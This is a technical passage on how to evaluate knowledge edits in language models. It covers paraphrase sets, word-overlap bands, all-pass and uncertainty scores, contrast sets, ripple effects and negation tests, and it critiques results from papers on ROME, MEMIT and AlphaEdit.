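Back-translation produces a paraphrase by translating a sentence into another language and back. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) used it because only 30% of the zsRE data came with paraphrases. Translating each question from English to German and back gave 25 candidates. The method needs no human writers, but many candidates differ from the original by only a word or two, and others change its meaning. Elazar and colleagues drew on an automatic collection built partly by back-translation, and they had to remove its incorrect paraphrases by hand.

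Many CounterFact paraphrases put unrelated sentences before the question. This tests whether the edit survives a change of context, but the question itself may hardly change, and few users would write such a prompt. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) instead adds text that disputes the edit. It follows the prompt with the target answer, an objection that this cannot be right, and a request to think again. The right answer is still the target, but the model may fail because it tends to give in to objections in general, so a failure is weak evidence about whether the edit survives rewording.

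People can write more varied paraphrases than any of these methods, but the work is slow and expensive, and a few writers will repeat their own habits. Some projects therefore use people mainly to check text rather than write it. For *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), five machine translation systems translated the ParaRel templates, and each reviewer then checked a random half of the templates in one language.

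Language models now write many of the paraphrases. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep the meaning and a neutral tone, use different wording and avoid phrases such as "Could you tell me". They reviewed only some of the results by hand. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) used ChatGPT to expand its templates from three to five per relation, with instructions to write simple sentences with nothing superfluous. Instructions like these tend to produce tidy questions and leave out the long, indirect or careless ones that users also write.

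Asking for more varied paraphrases makes it harder to keep the meaning fixed. In the test set from *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one rewording of "Where did Michael Harbottle study or work?" is "What paths of learning and labor did Michael Harbottle tread?" A good answer to the second question could describe a career without naming any institution.

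### From candidates to a test set

The first step is to write candidate paraphrases separately for each type of variation, such as a question, a sentence that starts with the subject and a form-like entry, because a general request for "six paraphrases" will probably produce six synonym swaps.

The tester then removes paraphrases that don't have the same meaning as the original prompt. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is true, and two statements with the same meaning entail each other. To check this, the tester first fills in the target answer to make each prompt a complete statement. "Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of English" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" entail each other. Both entail "Danielle Darrieux could speak English", but it entails neither of them, since many people speak English as a second language.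 "Danielle Darrieux could speak" would therefore be a bad test prompt, because "French" could still be a right answer.

A language model can do the first round of entailment checks, but people should review the paraphrases that pass. Mixing in sentences that are not paraphrases, as Elazar and colleagues did, shows whether the reviewers are reading carefully.

The tester then measures how far each paraphrase is from the edit prompt. A simple measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of different words that two prompts share divided by the number of different words in both together:

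$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

It is best to leave the subject's name out of the overlap calculation, because it would make every pair look similar. The overlap then places each prompt in a distance band, which here is near (at least 0.5), middle (0.2 to 0.5) or far (less than 0.2). Any cut-offs are a convention, so the tester should fix them before seeing results.

| Paraphrase | Main change | Overlap | Band |
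|---|---|---|---|
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | One synonym | 0.67 | Near |
| What is the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux? | Question form | 0.57 | Near |
| The language that Danielle Darrieux first learned as a child is | Words and syntax | 0.27 | Middle |
| Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of | Subject comes first | 0.25 | Middle |
| Name: Darrieux, Danielle. Mother tongue: | Layout and order of the name | 0.14 | Far |
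| La langue maternelle de Danielle Darrieux est | Language | 0.00 | Far |

The edit prompt, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", has five words without the name. The first paraphrase shares four of them, and the two prompts together contain six different words, so the overlap is 4/6. To test the effect of surrounding text as well, a tester can run each paraphrase alone and then after an unrelated sentence, leaving that sentence out when calculating the overlap.

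In the fifth paraphrase, the name ends in "Danielle" instead of "Darrieux". ROME and MEMIT edits depend on the name's last token, so they may fail here even though "mother tongue" is a familiar phrase. Word overlap does not measure this effect. For the sixth, the scorer has to accept "l'anglais" as the target answer.

Paraphrase success can differ between languages even when edit success is similar. In *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024), a multilingual version of MEMIT had almost the same edit success in English (89.4%) and Thai (88.2%), but its paraphrase success was 77.7% in English and 51.4% in Thai.

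Gu and colleagues define six levels of paraphrase, from a synonym swap to metaphor, and set a minimum score for similarity of meaning at each level. The minimum falls from 0.95 at the first level to 0.5 at the last, so the check is weakest for the prompts most likely to change the question. The first level also requires a Jaccard overlap above 0.9, which is almost impossible for short prompts if overlap is counted in words. Their own example changes "What artist created Call the Doctor?" to "Which artist made Call the Doctor?", which gives a word overlap of only 0.5. Applying the same standard of equal meaning at every level, and measuring overlap separately, avoids both problems.

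#### Which types has the editing method already seen?

Paraphrase tests should include some variation that is new to the editing method, because a method can be tuned to a particular type of paraphrase. ROME, for example, puts random text before the prompt when it fits an edit, and without that text its overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL falls from 89.2 to 86.1. CounterFact paraphrases also begin with unrelated sentences, so ROME has already had a chance to fit this type of variation.

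The effect can be much larger for methods that train on examples. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues compared the standard version of MEND with one trained on CounterFact records. Training raised paraphrase success from 65.4% to 97.0%, but the share of neighbour prompts on which the right answer remained more probable than the new one fell from 37.9% to 5.5%. A test set should therefore include at least one type of paraphrase that was not used in training or tuning, such as the form-like entry in the table, with its results reported separately.

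#### Does the unedited model answer consistently?

Before the edit, the model should answer "French" to all six prompts, or "le français" to the last one. If it responds to the form-like entry with a date of birth, and the edited model does the same, the layout probably caused both errors.

Such inconsistency was common in older models. When Elazar and colleagues restricted BERT-large to a list of possible answers for each relation, it still gave the same answer to only 61.1% of template pairs. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, three wordings produced Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg. Even when two templates differed only in details such as tense or word order, agreement was 78.7%. These figures do not apply to current models, but they show why a check before the edit is necessary.

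*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* deals with the problem by discarding every paraphrase that the unedited model answers differently from the original. This removes faulty prompts but makes the test easier, because the only wordings left are those the model already answers the same way. Marking the inconsistent prompts and reporting the score with and without them keeps the information. Another useful check is to give the unedited model the new fact in its prompt, followed by each paraphrase. If the model still does not produce "English" for one of them, that paraphrase is a poor test of any edit.

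### Why is an average not enough?

Recent papers still summarise paraphrase tests with an average. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) defines its paraphrase score as average accuracy over rewordings, and *KLOD* (2026) measures the share of correct tokens on a rephrased prompt under teacher forcing. An average can hide which kinds of wording fail and how many edits are affected, in addition to the problem of lenient scoring that Yang and colleagues criticise.

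The example below uses invented results for two methods, each with 100 edits and the six types of paraphrase from the Darrieux table. Figures are percentages of edits, except in the average row.

| Result | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 80 | 97 |
| Question form | 80 | 95 |
| Words and syntax | 80 | 88 |
| Subject comes first | 80 | 84 |
| Layout and order of the name | 80 | 70 |
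| Another language | 80 | 46 |
| Average paraphrase success | 80 | 80 |
| Edits that pass all six | 80 | 30 |

Both methods average 80%. With method A, 80 edits pass on every wording and the other 20 fail on every wording, so a developer can find the failed edits and repeat them. With method B, 70 edits fail on at least one wording. Broken down by distance band, B's scores are 96% on near paraphrases, 86% on middle ones and 58% on far ones, so a benchmark made up of near paraphrases would rank B well above A.

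The worst case is the lowest score for any one type of paraphrase, here 80% for A and 46% for B. It tells a user which wording to avoid. The share of edits that pass every paraphrase, or all-pass score, multiplies the results within each edit, so one failure makes the product zero:

$$\text{All-pass}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{p\in P_i}\mathbf{1}\left[G'(p)=o_i^*\right]$$

Calculating this figure requires the result for every prompt, because the scores for the six types alone don't determine it. With B's scores, it could be anywhere from 0% to 46%, depending on whether the failures fall on the same edits.

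On ParaRel, an unedited BERT-large gave the right answer to the standard template for 48.1% of facts and to at least one template for 65.7%, but to every template for only 29.5%. A large gap between one wording and all wordings can therefore occur without editing. The all-pass score also falls as the number of paraphrases rises. If each paraphrase had an independent 95% chance of success, 74% of edits would pass all six paraphrases in a set of six, and 60% would pass all ten in a set of ten. Papers that publish an all-pass score should therefore also report the number and types of paraphrases.

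Consistency cannot replace these scores. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, and it was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. An edited model that answers "French" to all six Darrieux prompts would also be perfectly consistent, even though the edit has failed. *UniArk* (2024) therefore also measures consistency among correct answers only.

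*UniArk* also distinguishes between comparing each paraphrase with the original prompt and comparing all paraphrases with one another. For the Darrieux edit, the first method requires six comparisons. The second requires 21 if it includes the edit prompt, and it also detects disagreements between two paraphrases whose answers both differ from the edit prompt's answer.

### Do answers become less stable after an edit?

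Pass marks depend on one answer per prompt, which may be correct by chance, and they can leave out what the model writes next. Gu and colleagues tried to edit a model to answer "yes" when asked whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had ever changed teams. After an AlphaEdit edit, the model began with "Yes" but then said that he had spent his entire career with the Golden State Warriors, and the edit still got a perfect score on the standard metrics.

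To detect such problems, the researchers measured how much a model's answers vary. They wrote six paraphrases of each question and sampled five answers to each paraphrase, both before and after a single edit. A separate model converted every answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, so similar answers lie close together. In the formulas below, *M* is the number of paraphrases, *K* is the number of answers per paraphrase, *h<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>* is the embedding of answer *i* to paraphrase *j*, and *h̄<sup>(j)</sup>* is the average embedding of the answers to that paraphrase.

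$$U_{\text{sampling}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left\lVert h_i^{(j)}-\bar h^{(j)}\right\rVert$$

$$U_{\text{rewording}}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j<\ell}\left\lVert \bar h^{(j)}-\bar h^{(\ell)}\right\rVert$$

The first quantity, which Gu and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread among repeated answers to the same wording. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the average distance between answers to different wordings. If a model always answered "English" to three paraphrases and "French" to the other three, the first would be zero and the second would be large. The total *U* is the average of the two, and the final score is its relative growth after the edit:

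$$\Delta U=\frac{U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the spread has grown by half. The results on zsRE were:

| Model | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.44 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Uncertainty also grew by 12% to 86% on two sets of Wikidata facts, but those figures are harder to interpret. In the example given for Llama-2, the edit changes the siblings of Basil Hamilton, but the paraphrases test another supposed fact about him, which actor plays him in a television series. The results for the two Llama models are also not directly comparable, because the researchers wrote more varied paraphrases for Llama-3 and prompted it to answer "I don't know" when unsure.

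Some of the growth in uncertainty may come from a conflict between the new answer and what the model learned in training, though Gu and colleagues attribute it to interference from changes to the weights. In their own results, IKE, an editor that supplies new facts in the prompt and doesn't change the weights, raised uncertainty on Llama-3-8B by 40% on zsRE, close to the figures for ROME and MEMIT. The measure also doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it can supplement the pass marks but not replace them.

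#### How well does the measure match human ratings?

The researchers compared the growth in uncertainty with human judgement on only 20 main questions, along with related questions about other facts. Two experts rated the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 means essentially correct. The table shows averages of the published scores for the edited question and two related ones.

| Method | Growth in uncertainty | Rating before | Rating after | Drop |
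|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.35 | 3.75 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| MEMIT | 0.43 | 3.77 | 3.08 | 0.68 |
| ROME | 0.54 | 2.78 | 2.18 | 0.60 |

Ratings fell after editing for all three methods, and the methods that increased uncertainty more had lower ratings afterwards. Gu and colleagues say this confirms their measure. However, ROME's ratings were already about a point lower before the edit, when the model should have been the same for every method. The drop in ratings is a fairer comparison, and it is larger for MEMIT than for ROME, although ROME increased uncertainty more. With three methods and 20 questions, the check supports the claim that answers got worse, but not using the measure to rank editors.

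#### Why might one edit disturb other facts?

The same paper offers a theory of interference. It writes the weight change made by a locate-then-edit method as *UV*<sup>⊤</sup>. (This *U* is a matrix, not the uncertainty above.) The columns of *V* determine which inputs the edit responds to, and those of *U* determine how the output changes. If *z* is the input for an unrelated fact, its output changes by *U*(*V*<sup>⊤</sup>*z*), and

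$$\lVert UV^{\top}z\rVert\leq\lVert U\rVert\,\lVert V^{\top}z\rVert$$

The layer's output does not change if *z* is at right angles to every column of *V*. Inputs in a real model rarely meet that condition exactly, so an edit will usually change the output for other facts at least slightly.

To test whether an editor could avoid this, Gu and colleagues added a penalty to ROME for affecting five other entities in Llama-2-7B. Stronger penalties slowed the edit. With a penalty weight above 0.05, ROME did not converge within 1,000 steps, when the suggested number is 25. This suggests that making the edit conflicts with protecting other facts, at least for this penalty.

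They also argue that AlphaEdit's projection offers little protection, but their explanation is inconsistent. They measured a matrix in one layer and found a rank of 14,326 out of a possible 14,336. If this matrix is the projection, AlphaEdit blocks changes in only about ten directions, which would be weak protection. But the appendix also treats the figure as the rank of the protected keys, which would leave only about ten directions for editing. AlphaEdit's 96.6% edit success in the comparison with human ratings fits the first interpretation much better.

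The inequality gives only an upper limit on interference. A small change in one layer may disappear in later layers or leave every answer the same, so the theory cannot predict how many other facts an edit will damage.

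## How is a contrast set built around an edit?

A paraphrase test can't catch a model that produces "English" whenever it reads the name Danielle Darrieux. To catch this error, a tester needs prompts that closely resemble the edit prompt but have a different right answer.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed contrast sets for language tasks in general, to address gaps in ordinary test data. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A model can exploit that pattern without understanding either sentence, and the test set won't reveal this because it has the same gap.

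A contrast set begins with one test item, called the pivot. An expert makes small but meaningful changes to it, most of which change the right answer. If *x* is the pivot, *x′* a changed version with right answer *y′*, and *d* a measure of distance between inputs, the contrast set is a sample from the pivot's neighbourhood:

$$C(x)\subseteq\{(x',y') : d(x,x')<\varepsilon\}$$

Gardner and colleagues have experts judge the distance from the pivot, the original test item, rather than calculate it. One pivot is a sentence describing a pair of photographs in which two chow dogs stand face to face. The sentence is true, but changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes it false. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every item right, including the pivot.

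The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets. Most items took one to three minutes to write (17 to 50 hours per 1,000 items), but grammatical parsing items took about 15 minutes each. The researchers wrote the items without looking at model outputs, so that the sets would not be tailored to one model's weaknesses. The table shows four of the results, in percent, for models at or near the state of the art in 2020.

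| Task | Original test | Contrast items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Sentences about photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions about numbers in a text (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

Model performance fell most on DROP, by almost 26 points, among the ten datasets. People did nearly as well on the contrast items as on the originals, so the contrast items were not simply harder. Human accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the contrast items, and the largest human drop on the four datasets checked was 6.8 points.

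The parsing result most resembles a failure that a tester might fear in an edited model. In "They demanded talks with", the words that follow determine whether the "with" phrase belongs to "demanded" or "talks". The parser had only these two plausible choices, yet it was consistent on just 17.3% of the sets. It apparently chose based on the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase itself. An edited model may likewise base its answer on the subject's name and ignore the rest of the prompt.

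In a contrast set, the change to the input usually changes the right answer, and the test is whether the model's answer changes to match. Adversarial examples instead change the input so that the model's answer changes although the right answer doesn't. Xie and colleagues collected prefixes because those prefixes had made edited models revert, so they are adversarial in this sense.

A failure on a contrast set shows that the model gets something wrong near the pivot, but a pass shows much less because no set can include every nearby prompt. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power.

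### Which changes suit a knowledge edit?

For a knowledge edit, the pivot is the edit prompt. The table shows six kinds of change applied to the Darrieux edit. Two of the kinds appear twice.

| Change | Test prompt | Right answer after the edit | How sure is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another subject | The mother language of Jean Gabin is | French | Certain |
| Another relation | Danielle Darrieux was born in the year | 1917 | Certain |
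| Another relation, possibly linked | Danielle Darrieux was born in the city of | Bordeaux | Disputed, since a native English speaker is less likely to come from Bordeaux |
| Negation | The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not | Anything but English | Certain that "English" is wrong, but many answers are right |
| True or false, new answer | True or false: the mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English | True | Certain |
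| True or false, old answer | True or false: the mother language of Danielle Darrieux is French | False | Nearly certain, though some people have two mother tongues |
| Reversed direction | An actress whose mother language is English is | Darrieux or thousands of others | Too open to score |
| Another time | In 1950, the mother language of Danielle Darrieux was | English | Certain, because a mother tongue doesn't change |

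How certain the right answer is depends on the relation as well as the type of change. Reversal works well for siblings, because if A is B's sibling, B is A's, but it is useless for mother tongues. Changing the date is most informative for facts that change over time. After an edit that makes Boris Johnson the British prime minister, the right answer for 2018 is still Theresa May, so an edit that replaces her in every year has changed too much.

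The prompts about another subject are the neighbour prompts used in the usual preservation scores. The other prompts still mention Darrieux, and editors that use the subject's name as their key are most likely to fail on these, as ROME did in the EVOKE tests.

With *C<sub>i</sub>* as the contrast set for edit *i*, including the edit prompt, the score is

$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{(q,y)\in C_i}\mathbf{1}\left[G'(q)=y\right]$$

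where *G′*(*q*) = *y* means that the answer is acceptable, so any language except English passes the negation item. This is the all-pass score for paraphrases with a different right answer for each item. It prevents two kinds of bad model from earning credit. The unedited model would pass the questions about Jean Gabin and the year 1917, so an average over the set would reward it for doing nothing. A model that answers "English" to every prompt about Darrieux would pass the edit prompt and the one about 1950. Neither model would pass the whole set. As with paraphrases, a published figure needs the number and types of items beside it.

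It also helps to keep separate results for each type of change. On DROP, Gardner and colleagues found that the model scored 47.3 on items that reordered events and 67.5 on items that added a step of reasoning, a difference that is lost in the overall score. They recommend labelling the types in advance so that no one has to sort errors into categories afterwards.

### Which facts should change with the edit?

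Many items in a contrast set concern facts that the edit doesn't mention. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) tried to decide systematically which of these facts should change. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, takes facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For 54 relations, the researchers wrote rules that derive the consequences of an edit and templates that turn those consequences into questions.

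The benchmark's questions are sorted by six criteria. In the main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last two columns of the table show percent accuracy on LLaMA, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over the benchmark's three subsets. The last column is for an unedited model with the new fact in its prompt, after the words "Imagine that".

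| Criterion | What it tests in the example | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 31.0 | 62.6 |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling now includes Carminowe's | 40.2 | 77.9 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Carminowe | 38.6 | 77.6 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 96.5 | 100.0 |
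| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 71.8 | 99.8 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged | 39.6 | 75.2 |

ROME edits almost always carried over to another name for the same subject, but usually not to facts one logical step away. ROME also damaged many facts that should have stayed the same. The researchers kept only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly, so its relation specificity score would be 100%. After a ROME edit, it was about 40%.

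The same filter removed edits that had failed on the edit prompt. The scores therefore cover only successful edits to facts in areas the model knew about, and they would probably be lower if all edits were tested. An answer counted as correct if an accepted name for the right object appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens. Pohl and colleagues found this string search unreliable for longer texts.

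Some average scores hide large differences between subsets. On LLaMA, ROME's preservation score was 97.6% for recently added facts and 100% for facts about popular subjects, but 17.8% for random facts. On GPT-J, its logical generalization score was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because a well-known subject has more related facts to update. Methods also have different strengths. On GPT-2 XL, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1% against 26.5%) but lower on the first kind of compositionality (17.0% against 37.9%).

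An edited model can fail a ripple test without giving the old answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them, declined to answer (for example with "unknown") in 45%, and wrote something else wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%. A tester should record which of these happened, since each needs a different repair.

RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edit, and none of its criteria tests facts about another time. Its table of statistics lists 4,000 edits, although the abstract gives 5,000. There are about 19 to 27 questions per edit. The researchers checked a sample of 200 questions and found all of them sound and 98.5% grammatical. They counted a question as sound if the types of its entities matched the relation, so this check doesn't establish that the expected answers were right.

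The Prince example shows how that can go wrong. Cohen and colleagues use his mother as an example of a fact that should not change, but one of their rules for generating questions derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother. By that rule, Prince should acquire Carminowe's mother. It would be just as logical for Carminowe to acquire Prince's mother, or for the two men to be half-brothers with the same father, and the edit doesn't determine which of these is true.

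### What if the right revision is undetermined?

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that this difficulty is inherent in editing. Philosophers call the underlying problem belief revision, the question of how someone should change their other beliefs after learning something that contradicts one of them. There is no agreed general answer for people, so benchmark designers can't look up the answer for models.

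One example is an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and nothing in the edit favours any of these possibilities. Even a plain negation can leave many possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she might live in many other places.

In other cases, the edit changes how likely another fact is, but nobody can say by how much. For example, learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change a model's estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous. Experts may disagree about the right probability, and if their estimates fall into two groups, the average represents neither. The right conclusion also depends on what else a model believes, so two models could reasonably respond differently to the same edit.

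Edits also come without context. "The Space Needle is in London" could mean that the tower was moved there or that it was built there, and only in the first case was it ever in Seattle. Some test questions are unclear even before an edit. In CounterFact, the expected answer for Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", but Hase and colleagues found 13 professions listed for him in a Google search.

#### A world where the right answer is known

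Hase and colleagues invented a world to obtain exact labels, and trained a small language model (83 million parameters) on sentences about it. They built dependencies into the data, so that a person's place of education affects the probability of each occupation. They then used a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities according to the evidence, to calculate what a rational reader of the same sentences should believe after each edit.

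If *s* is a person, *o<sub>u</sub>* a place of education and *o<sub>d</sub>* an occupation, the probability of the occupation is a sum over all the places where the person might have studied:

$$p(o_d\mid s)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid o_u)\,p(o_u\mid s)$$

Suppose an edited model gives a 95% probability that a person attended a particular university. In this invented example, 60% of that university's graduates become politicians, compared with 10% of people educated elsewhere. The probability that the person is a politician is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 57.5%, which makes "politician" the best answer but far from certain.

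Hase and colleagues edited the model with LoRA and tested 5,000 edits. The edited model always gave the target answer to the edit prompt, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed the most probable answer to a linked question, the model gave the new most probable answer only 1% of the time. The researchers tested one small model with one editing method, and they accept that a larger model might do better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail almost completely on consequences that are probable rather than certain, which RippleEdits doesn't measure.

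#### Leaving disputed items unscored

No such ideal reader exists to label questions about real facts, so the labels should come from informed people who agree. At least two of them should read the edit and each test question, without seeing any model's answer, and mark whether the right answer changes, stays the same or can't be determined. An item should be scored only if they agree on both the label and the answer. For the Darrieux edit, the question about her year of birth would be scored, but the one about her city of birth would probably be dropped.

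The model should still answer the disputed items, because a strange answer may reveal damage. For example, "English" is wrong as Darrieux's city of birth however the edit is interpreted. The results should include the number of unscored items, since a tester could otherwise raise a score by labelling hard questions as disputed. Calculating the score twice more, once with all disputed items counted as passes and once with them all counted as failures, shows how much the labels could change it.

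Using real changes instead of invented ones reduces the problem. For example, a tester can look up where May and Johnson each lived after he replaced her as prime minister. Hase and colleagues suggest using facts newer than a model's training data to find errors that the model can be expected to make, but such facts would also help here. However, a model cannot work out who is in a new cabinet from the edit alone, so the test should only include consequences that follow from the edit and from facts the model already knows.

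### Can an edited model tell "is" from "is not"?

Negation and true-or-false questions avoid most of these disputes because they concern the edited fact itself. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues used both to test nine locate-then-edit methods: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PMET, RECT, EMMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in consecutive batches of 100 facts, with 2,000 facts each from zsRE, MQuAKE, a version of CounterFact and a similar dataset called WikiCounterFact.

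In one test, each edit uses either the usual statement ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English") or its negation ("is not English"), and the test prompt ends in either "is" or "is not". The score for each of the four combinations is how often the model's output exactly matches the target, "English". A good editing method should score high when the edit and the prompt have the same form and low when only one of them contains "not".

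The table shows the published results in percent, averaged over the nine methods. The Qwen row for MQuAKE averages eight because the published table has no AlphaEdit result.

| Model and dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, CounterFact | 97.5 | 71.9 | 97.3 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3, zsRE | 95.2 | 86.6 | 94.6 | 86.2 |
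| Llama-3, MQuAKE | 92.4 | 59.0 | 91.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3, WikiCounterFact | 73.2 | 6.2 | 69.4 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 86.7 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5, zsRE | 87.6 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | 64.1 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5, WikiCounterFact | 44.4 | 9.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |

After edits on CounterFact, Llama-3 completed "is not" with the target in 72% of cases, although the edit had made that completion false. When the edit itself contained "not", the model still answered the question without "not" by giving the target 82% of the time. Editing the model with the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English would thus usually make it answer that her mother tongue is English.

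Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit creates a shortcut from the name to the target, bypassing the words between them. This is plausible because the key in these methods depends on the name and not on the words after it. The edited matrix therefore returns the same new value whether "is" or "is not" follows, and only later computation can distinguish the two prompts. The objective used to fit that value also rewards "English" after "is" but never penalises it after "is not".

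Their results don't fully support their conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. After an ordinary edit, Llama-3 produced the WikiCounterFact target on only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, depending on the method. In their table, the error rates on this dataset are much lower than on the others, although their discussion describes them as usually higher. The scoring rule has a large effect here too. By the two-candidate rule, Llama-3 ranked the target above the old answer on 76% to 81% of the same negated prompts. So in cases like this, the edit left "English" ranked above "French", but some other word usually ranked above both.

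#### The true-or-false test

In the other experiment, the model had to answer with one word, "True" or "False", to a complete statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". The right answer was always "True". The table shows the ranges of exact-match edit success and true-or-false accuracy across the nine methods, in percent.

| Dataset | Llama-3, edit success | Llama-3, true or false | Qwen2.5, edit success | Qwen2.5, true or false |
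|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 46.1–76.5 | 65.0–93.5 | 27.0–37.3 |
| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 60.0–70.9 | 62.8–96.5 | 45.6–55.4 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 16.3–34.2 | 14.2–72.4 | 11.9–74.1 |
| WikiCounterFact | 65.1–78.3 | 45.8–65.8 | 6.4–61.6 | 12.9–18.8 |

Most methods scored much lower on the true-or-false statements than on the edit prompt. On CounterFact, MEMIT fell from 98.2% to 64.6% with Llama-3, and from 93.4% to 37.3% with Qwen2.5. One exception was AlphaEdit with Llama-3 on WikiCounterFact, which scored 65.4% on the edit prompt and 65.8% on the statements. The two tests can also rank methods differently. On CounterFact with Llama-3, AlphaEdit had the lowest edit success of the nine methods but the highest true-or-false accuracy.

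The accuracy figures leave out some items. Liu and colleagues excluded statements to which the unedited model didn't reply with "True" or "False", and those it called true both before and after the edit. Writing *n*<sub>F→T</sub> for the number of answers that changed from "False" to "True", and so on, the accuracy is

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{n_{F\to T}}{n_{F\to T}+n_{F\to F}+n_{T\to F}}$$

if every edited model replies with one of the two words. An unedited model would score zero, so the figure measures a change that the edit produced. But since the right answer is always "True", a damaged model that called every statement true would score 100%. That might explain the odd result for EMMET on Qwen2.5 and MQuAKE, where it reached 74.1% on the statements with an edit success of only 38.2%. No other method exceeded 17% on the statements there.

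### Would an unedited model do any better?

One objection to the negation test is that language models handle "not" badly even without an edit. Liu and colleagues give no results for unedited models on negated prompts, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the error the edit caused.

Other work suggests that the objection has some merit. In the synthetic world of Hase and colleagues, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The average error was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 after, so editing barely changed it. Their small model seems never to have learned what "not" means. The error on true-or-false sentences did grow, from 0.40 to 0.52. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models misclassify negated text as containing hallucinations. Inserting 1,000 negated facts with AlphaEdit improved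 the results only slightly.

The missing baseline matters even for a model that understands negation perfectly. Before the edit, "English" is a true and natural completion of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Some of the 72% may therefore be answers that were correct before the edit and that the edit failed to change. These would still be failures to update, rather than a shortcut that the edit created.

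A prompt ending in "is not" has many right completions, including "French", "German" and "known", so it can't be scored against a single right answer. But the target, "English", is one of the few completions that the edit makes wrong. With so many alternatives, a high rate of "English" needs an explanation.

Pairing a negated edit with an ordinary question largely avoids the objection. The question contains no "not", and an unedited model would normally answer "French". CounterFact's targets are false, so the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English was already true before the edit. The right answer should therefore still be "French", although Liu and colleagues treat this combination as having no definite right answer. The 82% result with Llama-3 is good evidence that these methods insert the target regardless of what the sentence around it means. It doesn't show how often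 an ordinary edit fails, because few people would use these methods to insert a negated fact.

#### A fairer negation test

Four true-or-false statements can separate the possible causes. The columns on the right show how three faulty models would do: one that always answers "True", one that has learned the new fact but ignores "not", and one that the edit did not change.

| Statement about Darrieux's mother language | Right answer | Always "True" | Ignores "not" | Edit had no effect |
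|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is English | True | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| It is not English | False | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| It is French | False | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| It is not French | True | Pass | Fail | Fail |

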